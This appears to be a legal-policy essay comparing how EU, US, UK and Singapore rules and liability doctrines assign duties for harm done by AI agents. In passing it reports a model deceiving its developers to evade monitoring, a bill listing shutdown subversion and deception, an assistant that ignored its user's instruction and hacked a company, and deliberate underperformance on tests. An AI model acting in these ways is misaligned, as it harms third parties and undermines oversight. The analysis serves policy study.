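The duties now in force usually depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, how much money the developer earns, or what a system is for. These facts are easier to establish than an agent's plans or goals, which legislators have mostly avoided using as triggers. Only a few laws and bills base duties on how a model behaves.

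A hypothetical case shows how differently these triggers work. A startup with eight employees sells a purchasing agent built on a large developer's model, and a chain of cafés uses it to keep its kitchens stocked. The agent forecasts demand, finds suppliers, negotiates with their sales staff by email, places the orders and pays. Nobody at the chain approves any of these steps, so the agent is at or near the top of most autonomy scales. It misreads a price list and spends €180,000 on coffee that the chain cannot use or return.

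### The EU's rules for AI systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build from them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent runs on someone else's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately, and a different company may be responsible for each.

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. This threshold is very low because some independence from human involvement is enough. A program that recommends films qualifies, as does an agent that makes purchases.

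The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of systems and models cover them. It describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

The heavier duties on systems, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and vehicles, or for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. These duties begin in December 2027 for the listed purposes and in August 2028 for regulated products.

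Buying coffee is not on the list, so the purchasing agent is not high-risk, even though it can spend the chain's money unsupervised. Software that scores job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision. Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Autonomy matters more once a system is classified. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy when identifying its risks.

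This is easier to defend than it looks, because the Act mainly protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The café chain chose its own software, but a rejected job applicant has no say in which software the employer uses.

A provider could try to avoid a test based on intended use by misdescribing its system's purpose. The draft guidelines try to prevent this. Regulators may infer the purpose from advertising and technical documents, and a contract term that forbids high-risk use is not enough if those materials suggest otherwise, as Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Act Update*. Regulators would also assess agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose as one system, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment system into several agents that each look harmless. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the test is harder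 to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because its advertising may mention none of the listed purposes even though customers can use it for most of them.

One duty does apply to the startup. Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The purchasing agent must therefore identify itself as AI to the suppliers' sales staff. A similar notice might have helped in the Davos case, but it would not have prevented the coffee order.

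### The EU's rules for AI models

Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Engineers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

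C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the EU's threshold and about a tenth of California's.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Point (e) covers the model's measured capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

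This is the closest EU law comes to using planning or tool use as a trigger. But the Act sets no level of autonomy at which the Commission must designate a model, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will be covered. Designation also adds duties only for the model's developer. If the Commission designated the model inside the purchasing agent, the startup and the café chain would gain no duties.

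Developers can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, they should consider a model's capacity for autonomous operation and long-horizon planning, and its access to tools, when they assess its risks. The Code also suggests safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and track incidents. Autonomy, planning and tool access therefore affect what a developer has to examine, even when compute alone triggered the duties.

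### How a deployer becomes a provider

A business that only uses an AI system has lighter duties than the company that provides it. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, however, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
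- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose the café chain tells the agent to find weekend staff, and the agent starts screening applicants. This changes the agent's purpose to recruitment, so once the high-risk rules apply, the chain must supply risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it did not write. The startup stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help with information and access unless it clearly ruled out turning its agent into a high-risk system.

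The agent is no more autonomous than before, and a manager caused the whole change by typing one sentence. The rule makes sense for a company that deliberately repurposes a product, but it is harsh on a café manager who doesn't know an instruction can have this effect. Startups that sell flexible agents would do well to block such instructions or at least warn about them.

An agent may also change without any new instruction, for example as it accumulates memories of past jobs. Nannini and colleagues ask when such change goes beyond what the provider anticipated and becomes a "substantial modification". They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts.

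Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A small startup that fine-tunes a leading model will use far less than that.

### Size thresholds in American states

California's SB 53 bases developers' duties on training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish information about a new model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

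New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and follows the same general model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

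SB 53 bases some duties on a model's behaviour, but only for companies it already covers because of their size. For example, a developer must report an incident in which its model deceived it to get round controls or monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Proving this takes good records of what the model did, and the law requires those records only from companies that can afford to keep them.

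The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley, would have the Department of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. According to the website Congress Docket, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its list of "adverse" incidents includes loss of control and scheming.

None of the three state laws places duties on the startup or the café chain. They also address far larger harms than the coffee order. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. AB 316, California's ban on the autonomy defence, has no size threshold, but it does not require anyone to prevent such an order.

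### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter federal bill that combines a compute threshold, a test of overall capability and a list of forbidden traits.

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the proposed ban would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to develop or sell such systems.

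The capability test supports a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and those that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equals people at a wide range of office work would fit the summary's definition, but might not fit one that requires it to beat them at most tasks. A court would also have to decide whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert.

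The Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence would also prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of such a characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six include the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. When Sanders and Casar first announced the bill, they also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of a forbidden ability, according to the Office of Sen.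 Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

Reason, which opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors' press release supports this, since it describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Lawyers could also dispute for years whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research.

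The bill's coverage of today's models may be intentional, because the sponsors want to stop frontier development for now. The breadth of the individual traits is a bigger problem. If the purchasing agent falsely tells a coffee supplier that it has a better offer, it has deceived a human. Read literally, the bill might then prohibit the café chain from deploying it. A court would probably require a kind of deception that could plausibly lead to superintelligence, but the chain would risk criminal penalties by relying on that interpretation. Reason notes that the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and they run to 20 years in prison.

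Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, covering only AI that designs and builds better AI.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has no legal threshold for agents. In January 2026 IMDA published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary guide to matching controls to risk. IMDA recommends that organisations consider what data an agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, whether its actions are reversible, and how much it decides for itself. They should then restrict its tools and permissions, require human approval at important points, test and monitor it, and make sure users understand what it can do and their own responsibilities.

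For the café chain, this would probably mean letting the agent reorder milk from a familiar supplier, but having a manager approve large payments and first orders from new suppliers. A competent manager would have had a good chance of stopping the coffee order. Of the rules and proposals described so far in this section, only Singapore's framework is clearly aimed at this kind of precaution, and it is voluntary. Like professional rules, it could still be useful evidence in a negligence claim.

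### Who has duties in the purchasing case

The table assumes that the developer trained its model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earns more than $500 million a year and is subject to each of these laws. It also assumes that the chain uses the agent only to buy supplies.

| Rule | Trigger | Model developer | Startup | Café chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on systemic-risk models | Training compute, or designation | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | None | None |
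| EU high-risk duties | Intended use | None | None | None, unless it changes the purpose |
| EU disclosure duty | Direct contact with people | None for this agent | Make the agent identify itself | None |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Compute and revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents; audits in Illinois | None | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Compute, capability and traits | Pause, then a charter; a ban if the model has a listed trait | Possibly a charter or a ban | Possibly a ban |
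| Singapore's framework | None; controls depend on risk | No legal duty | No legal duty; build limits and approval steps | No legal duty; use them and monitor the agent |

Other laws may apply depending on what the agent does. For finance agents, Nannini and colleagues list data protection law when the agent handles information about a supplier's staff, and high-risk duties when it assesses people's creditworthiness.

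The agent's autonomy hardly affects the duties in the table. If a manager approved every order, each company would still have the same duties under the laws now in force. The developer has the most duties, but it never sees the café's orders. If the startup switched to a much smaller model, the developer's extra duties would disappear, even though the agent would probably make more mistakes.

### Bright lines and behavioural tests

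A bright line is a threshold that a company can check without much argument, such as a compute figure. A behavioural test depends on what a model does, or can do, when someone examines it. Intended use falls between the two, because assessing it requires judgement but not testing the model.

| Trigger | Cost of applying it | How a company might avoid it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very low; the developer plans its computing in advance | Train just below the line, or make a small model imitate a large one | Misses small models with dangerous abilities |
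| Revenue | Very low; it is in the accounts | Move revenue to another company, unless the law counts affiliates | Misses a rich laboratory that sells nothing yet |
| Intended use | Moderate; lawyers read the advertising and documents | Describe the product vaguely | Misses dangerous agents in unlisted jobs |
| Behaviour | High; it needs skilled testers and access to the model | Avoid testing, or make the model underperform | Misses behaviour that did not appear in the test |

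Compute also has an important advantage as a trigger for a ban or a pause, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. A developer can discover a system's traits only after building it, and by then the system may already be illegal to possess.

But a fixed compute figure goes out of date in two ways. First, leading models use more compute each year. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that their training compute was growing four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months, so leading models would reach California's line only a year and a half after the EU's. Second, developers need less compute over time to get the same performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the amount required halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 2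 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a new model with the same ability would take 5 × 10²⁴ operations 16 months later, which is below the EU's line.

A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary models and misses a growing number of small but capable ones. The Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

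Behavioural tests will probably last longer, because it will still matter in ten years whether a model searches for passwords it wasn't given. But their wording can become outdated. "Automating AI research" presumably sounded like a distant warning sign a few years ago, and the sponsors of the superintelligence bill now say current models do it.

A ban on a trait also discourages developers from testing for it, much as liability for known risks does. They have much less to lose if they only have to report and fix the trait when they find it. SB 53 and the EU's rules for models handle this fairly well because they assign the duty to assess risks by size, so a company cannot avoid it by not looking for risks. Neither approach addresses a deployer that lets a badly chosen agent spend money overnight.

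### Whether the law should define an agent

Most of these laws do not define "AI agent". Nannini and colleagues say the EU's legislators deliberately left out a definition so that the rules would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed.

In *Position: AI Agents & Liability*, Dunlop, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in liability law. They note that nobody agrees on what an AI agent is, and argue that policymakers should focus on the properties of these systems instead of the threshold at which one becomes an agent. Researchers already study many of these properties, and their findings can help show which harms were foreseeable and what a developer could reasonably have done about them. For the purchasing agent, the relevant property is the ability to make payments without approval. A court could find that an oversized order was a foreseeable harm and that an enforced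 spending limit was a reasonable precaution without deciding whether the software is an agent.

The drawback is that a small company has to check many properties against many laws. Nannini and colleagues map the AI Act alongside eight other EU laws and propose a twelve-step compliance process. They say the provider's basic task is to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. That is a lot of work for eight employees, but the startup would need much of the same inventory to set sensible limits on its agent. It would also learn far more from the inventory than from a legal opinion on the meaning of "agent".

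Some duties do seem to need a definition of an agent, because they make sense only for software that acts on someone's behalf. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill covering consumer-facing programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools autonomously. Such an agent would need an authorisation from its user that is documented, limited in scope and revocable, and would have to keep records of its actions. This rule would have helped Heyneman by requiring a record of what he allowed the agent to do. But because the bill covers only consumer-facing agents, the café chain's agent would probably fall outside the definition, although it can spend far more in a night than most households' agents could.

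## Fault, strict liability and staged authorisation compared

When an agent or a company crosses a legal threshold, lawmakers still have to choose which rule applies. They could make the company pay only if it was careless, or for every loss its agent causes. They could also limit beforehand what an agent can commit people to.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new safety rules, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue. In Europe, calls for AI liability legislation have revived since the Commission withdrew its proposed directive, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

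### When a precaution is worth its cost

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of a breakaway (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

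B < P × L

The expected harm is P × L, the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so economists compare the cost of each precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers run an agent 100,000 times a year and one run in 10,000 costs a stranger €5,000. The expected harm is ten losses a year, or €50,000. The developer can halve that harm by adding a safeguard that costs €15,000 a year. The deployer can prevent 80% of whatever harm remains by adding an approval step that costs €40,000 in staff time.

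| Precautions | Cost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Safeguard only | €15,000 | €25,000 | €40,000 |
| Approval step only | €40,000 | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| Both | €55,000 | €5,000 | €60,000 |

The safeguard costs €15,000 and prevents €25,000 of harm, so a developer that omits it is careless. The approval step costs €40,000 and would prevent €40,000 of harm if used alone. Once the safeguard is in place, the step prevents only another €20,000 of harm, so reasonable care does not require it.

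Therefore, neither a court nor the deployer can judge whether the deployer took enough care without knowing what the developer did. This is a good reason to make developers disclose their safeguards.

The 80% figure is also high. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, only 13.6% refused a dangerous command. At that rate, the approval step would prevent €6,800 of harm, even without the safeguard.

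Such figures are rarely available in real cases. Nobody knows how often a general-purpose assistant will cause a serious loss, and the rate may change whenever the provider switches models. Courts mostly weigh risks and costs without putting numbers on them.

### Who bears the remaining harm

If the developer adds the safeguard and the deployer sensibly skips the approval step, the agent still causes €25,000 of harm a year.

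| Rule | Who bears the €25,000 |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The victims, because nobody was careless |
| Product liability | The victims, unless they prove that the agent was defective despite the safeguard |
| Strict liability for the developer | The developer, which may pass it on in its prices |
| Strict liability for the deployer | The deployer |
| Strict liability for the developer, with a promise by the deployer to reimburse it | The deployer, if it can pay |

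The developer has the same reason to add the safeguard under negligence and strict liability, because doing so saves it €10,000 under either rule. Under strict liability, it pays €40,000 with the safeguard, including compensation, and €50,000 without it. Under negligence, it pays €15,000 with the safeguard and €25,000 without it, as compensation for the losses the safeguard would have prevented.

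Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) points out that courts judging negligence look at how carefully someone did something, but seldom at how often they did it. A company that takes reasonable care therefore pays nothing for the remaining harm, however much it expands the activity. Under strict liability it pays for that harm too, so it also has a reason to do less of the activity.

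In the invented case, each run with the safeguard causes 25 cents of harm on average. Suppose 30,000 of the runs are trivial jobs worth 10 cents each to the deployer. Together, these runs produce €3,000 of benefit and €7,500 of harm. A deployer liable only for carelessness would keep running them, but a strictly liable one would stop.

Shavell's point matters for agents because running one again costs little. But if the developer is liable, it has to charge per run to discourage trivial jobs. Passing the cost of liability on through a flat subscription would raise the price for everyone without giving any customer a reason to run the agent less.

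Shavell also analysed a corresponding weakness of strict liability, which is that victims who always receive full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. Courts can deal with much of this problem by awarding careless victims less.

### Alice's case under negligence

IMDA's working group applied both rules to the case of Alice, whose AI assistant hacked the cloud company Z to book her a class, harming Z and its customers.

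The group doubted whether Company Y, the assistant's provider, owed these victims a duty of care. But companies intend their agents for large-scale use, and people expect the companies to keep fixing security flaws after release. That continuing role might bring them close enough to the victims for a duty to arise, though a court would have to set its limits.

The group then considered what each party could have done within its control. The browser tool's supplier was hard to fault, since its software correctly carried out the model's clicks. The supplier might have been careless if the hack went through a website known to be harmful, because it could have blocked that site.

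Z had taken industry-standard security measures, but the group wondered whether companies should now take specific precautions against agents, such as a CAPTCHA test to keep them out. If Z's precautions were inadequate, a court could reduce its compensation, and Z might itself be liable to its customers.

Alice's instructions probably made no difference. If its written reasoning can be trusted, the agent noted her request that it ask first and then disregarded it, so a better prompt might have failed too.

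Members disagreed about how serious these problems of proof were. Some thought them a normal part of litigation, which courts could manage by dividing fault between the parties. Others thought proof was much harder with AI agents than with other products, because claimants have so little of the information. A majority believed existing law could handle many cases, but that still left the question of harm that nobody's carelessness had caused.

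### Alice's case under strict liability

The group considered making several companies strictly liable together. Z could claim from either the model developer or Y, and those two could argue afterwards about their shares. They would still need the technical evidence for that, but the victims would not have to wait for it. Alternatively, the law could name one company to pay first, because of its finances or its closeness to the events. The group expected either choice to be complicated.

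Supporters hoped for quicker compensation and for agents with a narrower scope and better safeguards, while opponents feared that claims would be unlimited and users would become less careful. The group included staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, academics, and lawyers in private practice. IMDA does not identify who took which side.

Members also disagreed about a comparison with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a reservoir's owners were liable, without proof of carelessness, after its water flooded a neighbouring mine. Some thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the escaping water. Others were wary of treating AI as a dangerous thing.

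Solicitors Journal describes an analogy between AI agents and animals. The keeper of a wild animal may be strictly liable for the harm it does, while the keeper of a domesticated one is typically liable only if they were at fault or knew it was dangerous. A highly autonomous agent with broad permissions might resemble the wild animal. But a tiger is a wild animal wherever it lives, while the same OpenAI model could be far less dangerous in a public product than in a laboratory test, so a court would have to classify the whole product rather than the model.

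The group discussed several compromises:

- Strict liability could apply only to certain high-risk uses, or only to products sold to consumers.
- The law could cap the amount a company has to pay.
- It could cover only victims within one or two steps of the agent.
- Companies could stay liable only for fault, but have to disprove it in some circumstances.

A one-step limit would probably cover Z, whose servers the agent attacked, but not the customers whose documents leaked as a result. This would be odd, because the customers had even less chance than Z to prevent the harm.

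### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by the senior judge Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on the same problem, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement is not binding. It describes existing English law, whereas the Singapore group also considered changing the law. It defines AI simply as technology that is autonomous, so it has no threshold separating agents from simpler systems.

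The Taskforce also concluded that contract and negligence can deal with most cases. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it considered a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability depends largely on how autonomous the system is and how much supervision it had or should have had. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* interprets this to mean that a developer's risk of liability rises as its system does more without human input.

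The exception could defeat the claims in Alice's case, because a break-in is arguably not the kind of act anyone expects from a booking assistant. The statement also suggests that developers of general-purpose models are usually less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses of them. An assistant like Alice's is both highly autonomous and general-purpose, so the Taskforce's general guidance supports arguments both for and against its developer's liability.

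Other parts of the statement are more helpful to victims. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that providing software updates could support a duty of care, much as some members of the Singapore group suggested. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) highlights two further points:

- Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, stay with the organisation whoever does the work. It would probably be liable if an AI system caused the harm, even if choosing to use the system was not careless.
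- If several careless companies each contributed to one harm, a victim may only have to prove that a company's contribution was material. This could help when no single company's failing was enough to cause the harm.

Strict product liability in England mostly covers AI built into physical goods, though the Law Commission is reviewing this. Where it doesn't apply and nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". In the invented example, the victims would bear the €25,000 loss.

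Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the gap over proving causation is more theoretical than real, because courts have found ways to handle hard cases such as those over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. That is some reassurance for a victim who cannot prove which careless company caused the harm, but it doesn't help someone who was harmed even though every company took care. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps remain, especially for model developers.

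### Traffic lights for an agent's authority

The law could clarify what contracts an agent has authority to make. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes EU rules under which an agent can make a valid contract without human review. The contract would normally bind the deployer, even if the agent had broken a private limit on its authority. It would not bind the deployer if the other party knew, or should have known, that the agent was exceeding its authority.

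Deployers would notify the other party of an agent's authority by choosing a standard grade and displaying it as a traffic light. Other companies' software would read the same information from a digital certificate. Hacker and Holweg give the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which could have carried a notice that it was authorised to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts. Any discount it promised would then have been void.

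Their proposal does not define the individual colours. The table uses invented examples to show how each might work for the café chain's purchasing agent.

| Colour | What the agent agrees to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Green | €300 of milk from a regular supplier | Binds the chain immediately |
| Amber | €180,000 of coffee | Binds the chain only if a manager confirms |
| Red | The sale of one of the cafés | Does not bind the chain |

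The certificate is separate from the conversation because people can manipulate what a chatbot writes. In one widely reported case, a user manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into accepting an absurd offer. A certificate that the model cannot edit would still show the agent's true authority.

With an amber light, the Davos organisers would have known that a sponsorship needed Heyneman's confirmation, even if his agent did not recognise that it was making a promise. Without one, Hacker and Holweg's basic rule would be hard on him. He would be bound regardless of his private instructions, unless the organisers should have realised that the agent had no authority to spend so much. The default setting that providers choose would therefore be very important for customers who never change it.

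Hacker and Holweg also want a statutory list of transactions that no AI agent can conclude, or that need extra safeguards. The list could include disposing of a business's core assets, structural corporate acts and commitments above a set value, perhaps €1 million depending on the industry. German law already sets similar limits for people. A general commercial agent has no authority to sell the whole business or its land.

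A limit of €1 million would not have stopped the Davos deal or the coffee order. A limit based on the size of the business would protect small companies better, but a supplier might struggle to work out what the limit was.

Traffic lights can help only those who deal with the agent. Z never agreed to anything, so a traffic light could not have warned it about the hack. For agents in high-risk uses, Hacker and Holweg separately propose minimum intervals for human review and records of what the reviewers found.

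### Contracts that move the loss

Whatever rule a legislature chooses, companies will try to shift the cost by contract. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual terms for business customers. Suppliers provide the software "as is", exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid. They may cover claims that the software infringes intellectual property, but typically not claims by people the agent has harmed.

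Suppose the café chain pays its startup €6,000 a year. If the startup's liability is capped at one year's fees, the chain would lose at least €174,000 on the €180,000 coffee order, even if the order was the startup's fault.

Contracts can also undo the incentives that a liability rule creates. If a deployer promises to reimburse a strictly liable developer for every claim, the developer no longer saves anything by spending €15,000 on the safeguard. A large deployer might notice this and insist on the safeguard, but a consumer who clicks through terms of use will not. IMDA's group expected stronger companies to keep pushing losses onto weaker ones under any liability rule.

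Clifford Chance recommends that customers negotiate higher liability caps, access to the agent's logs and wider protection against claims, but says this may be impossible for off-the-shelf products. Customers can still restrict what the agent does. IMDA gives the example of a company that reviews its agent's purchases once a week and negotiates a right to cancel them within that week. The café chain could have used such a clause to return the coffee, though suppliers would probably charge for it.

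Contracts often also make the customer responsible for complying with regulations. This is a particular problem for a deployer that becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. Hacker and Holweg point out that the Act's cooperation rules give such a deployer no right to demand information from the developer of the underlying model, even though only the developer may know how the model was trained. They propose extending those rules to model developers.

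### Insurance

Liability insurance covers only what the policyholder owes. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing for the remaining €25,000, so its insurer would pay none of it and the victims would need their own insurance. Under strict liability, the developer's policy could cover that amount. Requiring agent companies to buy insurance therefore protects victims much less if the companies are liable only for carelessness.

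Insurance is most useful for rare, large losses. A startup could budget for five €5,000 claims a year, but one €2 million claim might bankrupt it. An insurer can spread that risk across many companies. It can also encourage care by charging less for an agent with an enforced spending limit, or by making the insured company pay the first part of each claim.

This insurance is difficult to price because past losses are a poor guide to the risk from an agent whose model has just changed. Many losses may also occur at once. Car crashes are mostly independent, but a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of insured companies on the same day. Insurers might set low coverage limits or refuse to cover some agents, so a legislature that made insurance compulsory could end up deciding which companies stay in business.

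IMDA left insurance for further study. In the United States, the government's preference for liability over regulation is likely to cause fights over who pays, according to *Trump's AI liability push opens blame game for models gone rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

### Objections to strict liability

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if American courts consider AI socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Legislators could still impose it, but would have to deal with several objections.

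One objection to strict liability is that companies' exposure would be open-ended. A factory's owner can roughly predict whom an explosion would injure, but a general-purpose agent might harm almost anyone with an internet connection. Companies could respond by withdrawing useful products. A cap on liability or a list of covered uses would make the risk easier to predict, but victims would bear any loss above the cap.

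Another problem is moral hazard, which means people take less care when someone else bears the cost. A user might give an agent reckless instructions if its provider always paid for the harm. Reducing a reckless user's own compensation would partly address this, and the provider could also recover money from that user after compensating anyone else who was harmed.

Under strict liability, careful and careless companies both have to pay for the harm they cause, so the complaint that it treats them alike is partly true. But in the invented example, the careful company causes less harm, and its total bill is €40,000 instead of €50,000. Some members of IMDA's group also replied that even a careful company chose to release an agent it knew to be unpredictable.

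The careful company's advantage depends on victims claiming compensation. If only half of them do, the safeguard costs the developer €15,000 but saves it only €12,500 in compensation, so the developer is better off without it. Some victims will not claim because they cannot tell whose agent harmed them. Negligence has the same weakness, so a legislature might need to require some safeguards directly whichever rule it chose.

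Strict liability could also favour large developers, which can survive a year of heavy claims. But exempting small companies would leave their victims without compensation and encourage large companies to put their riskiest agents in small subsidiaries. Negligence can also be expensive for a startup, because hiring experts to prove that it took reasonable care could easily cost more than paying a €5,000 claim.

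The effect on innovation is harder to judge. A developer does not collect all the benefits of a useful agent, so making it pay for all the harm could discourage worthwhile work. Under negligence, however, the people who happen to be harmed subsidise that work. A government that wants to support AI development could spread the cost more fairly by using tax revenue.
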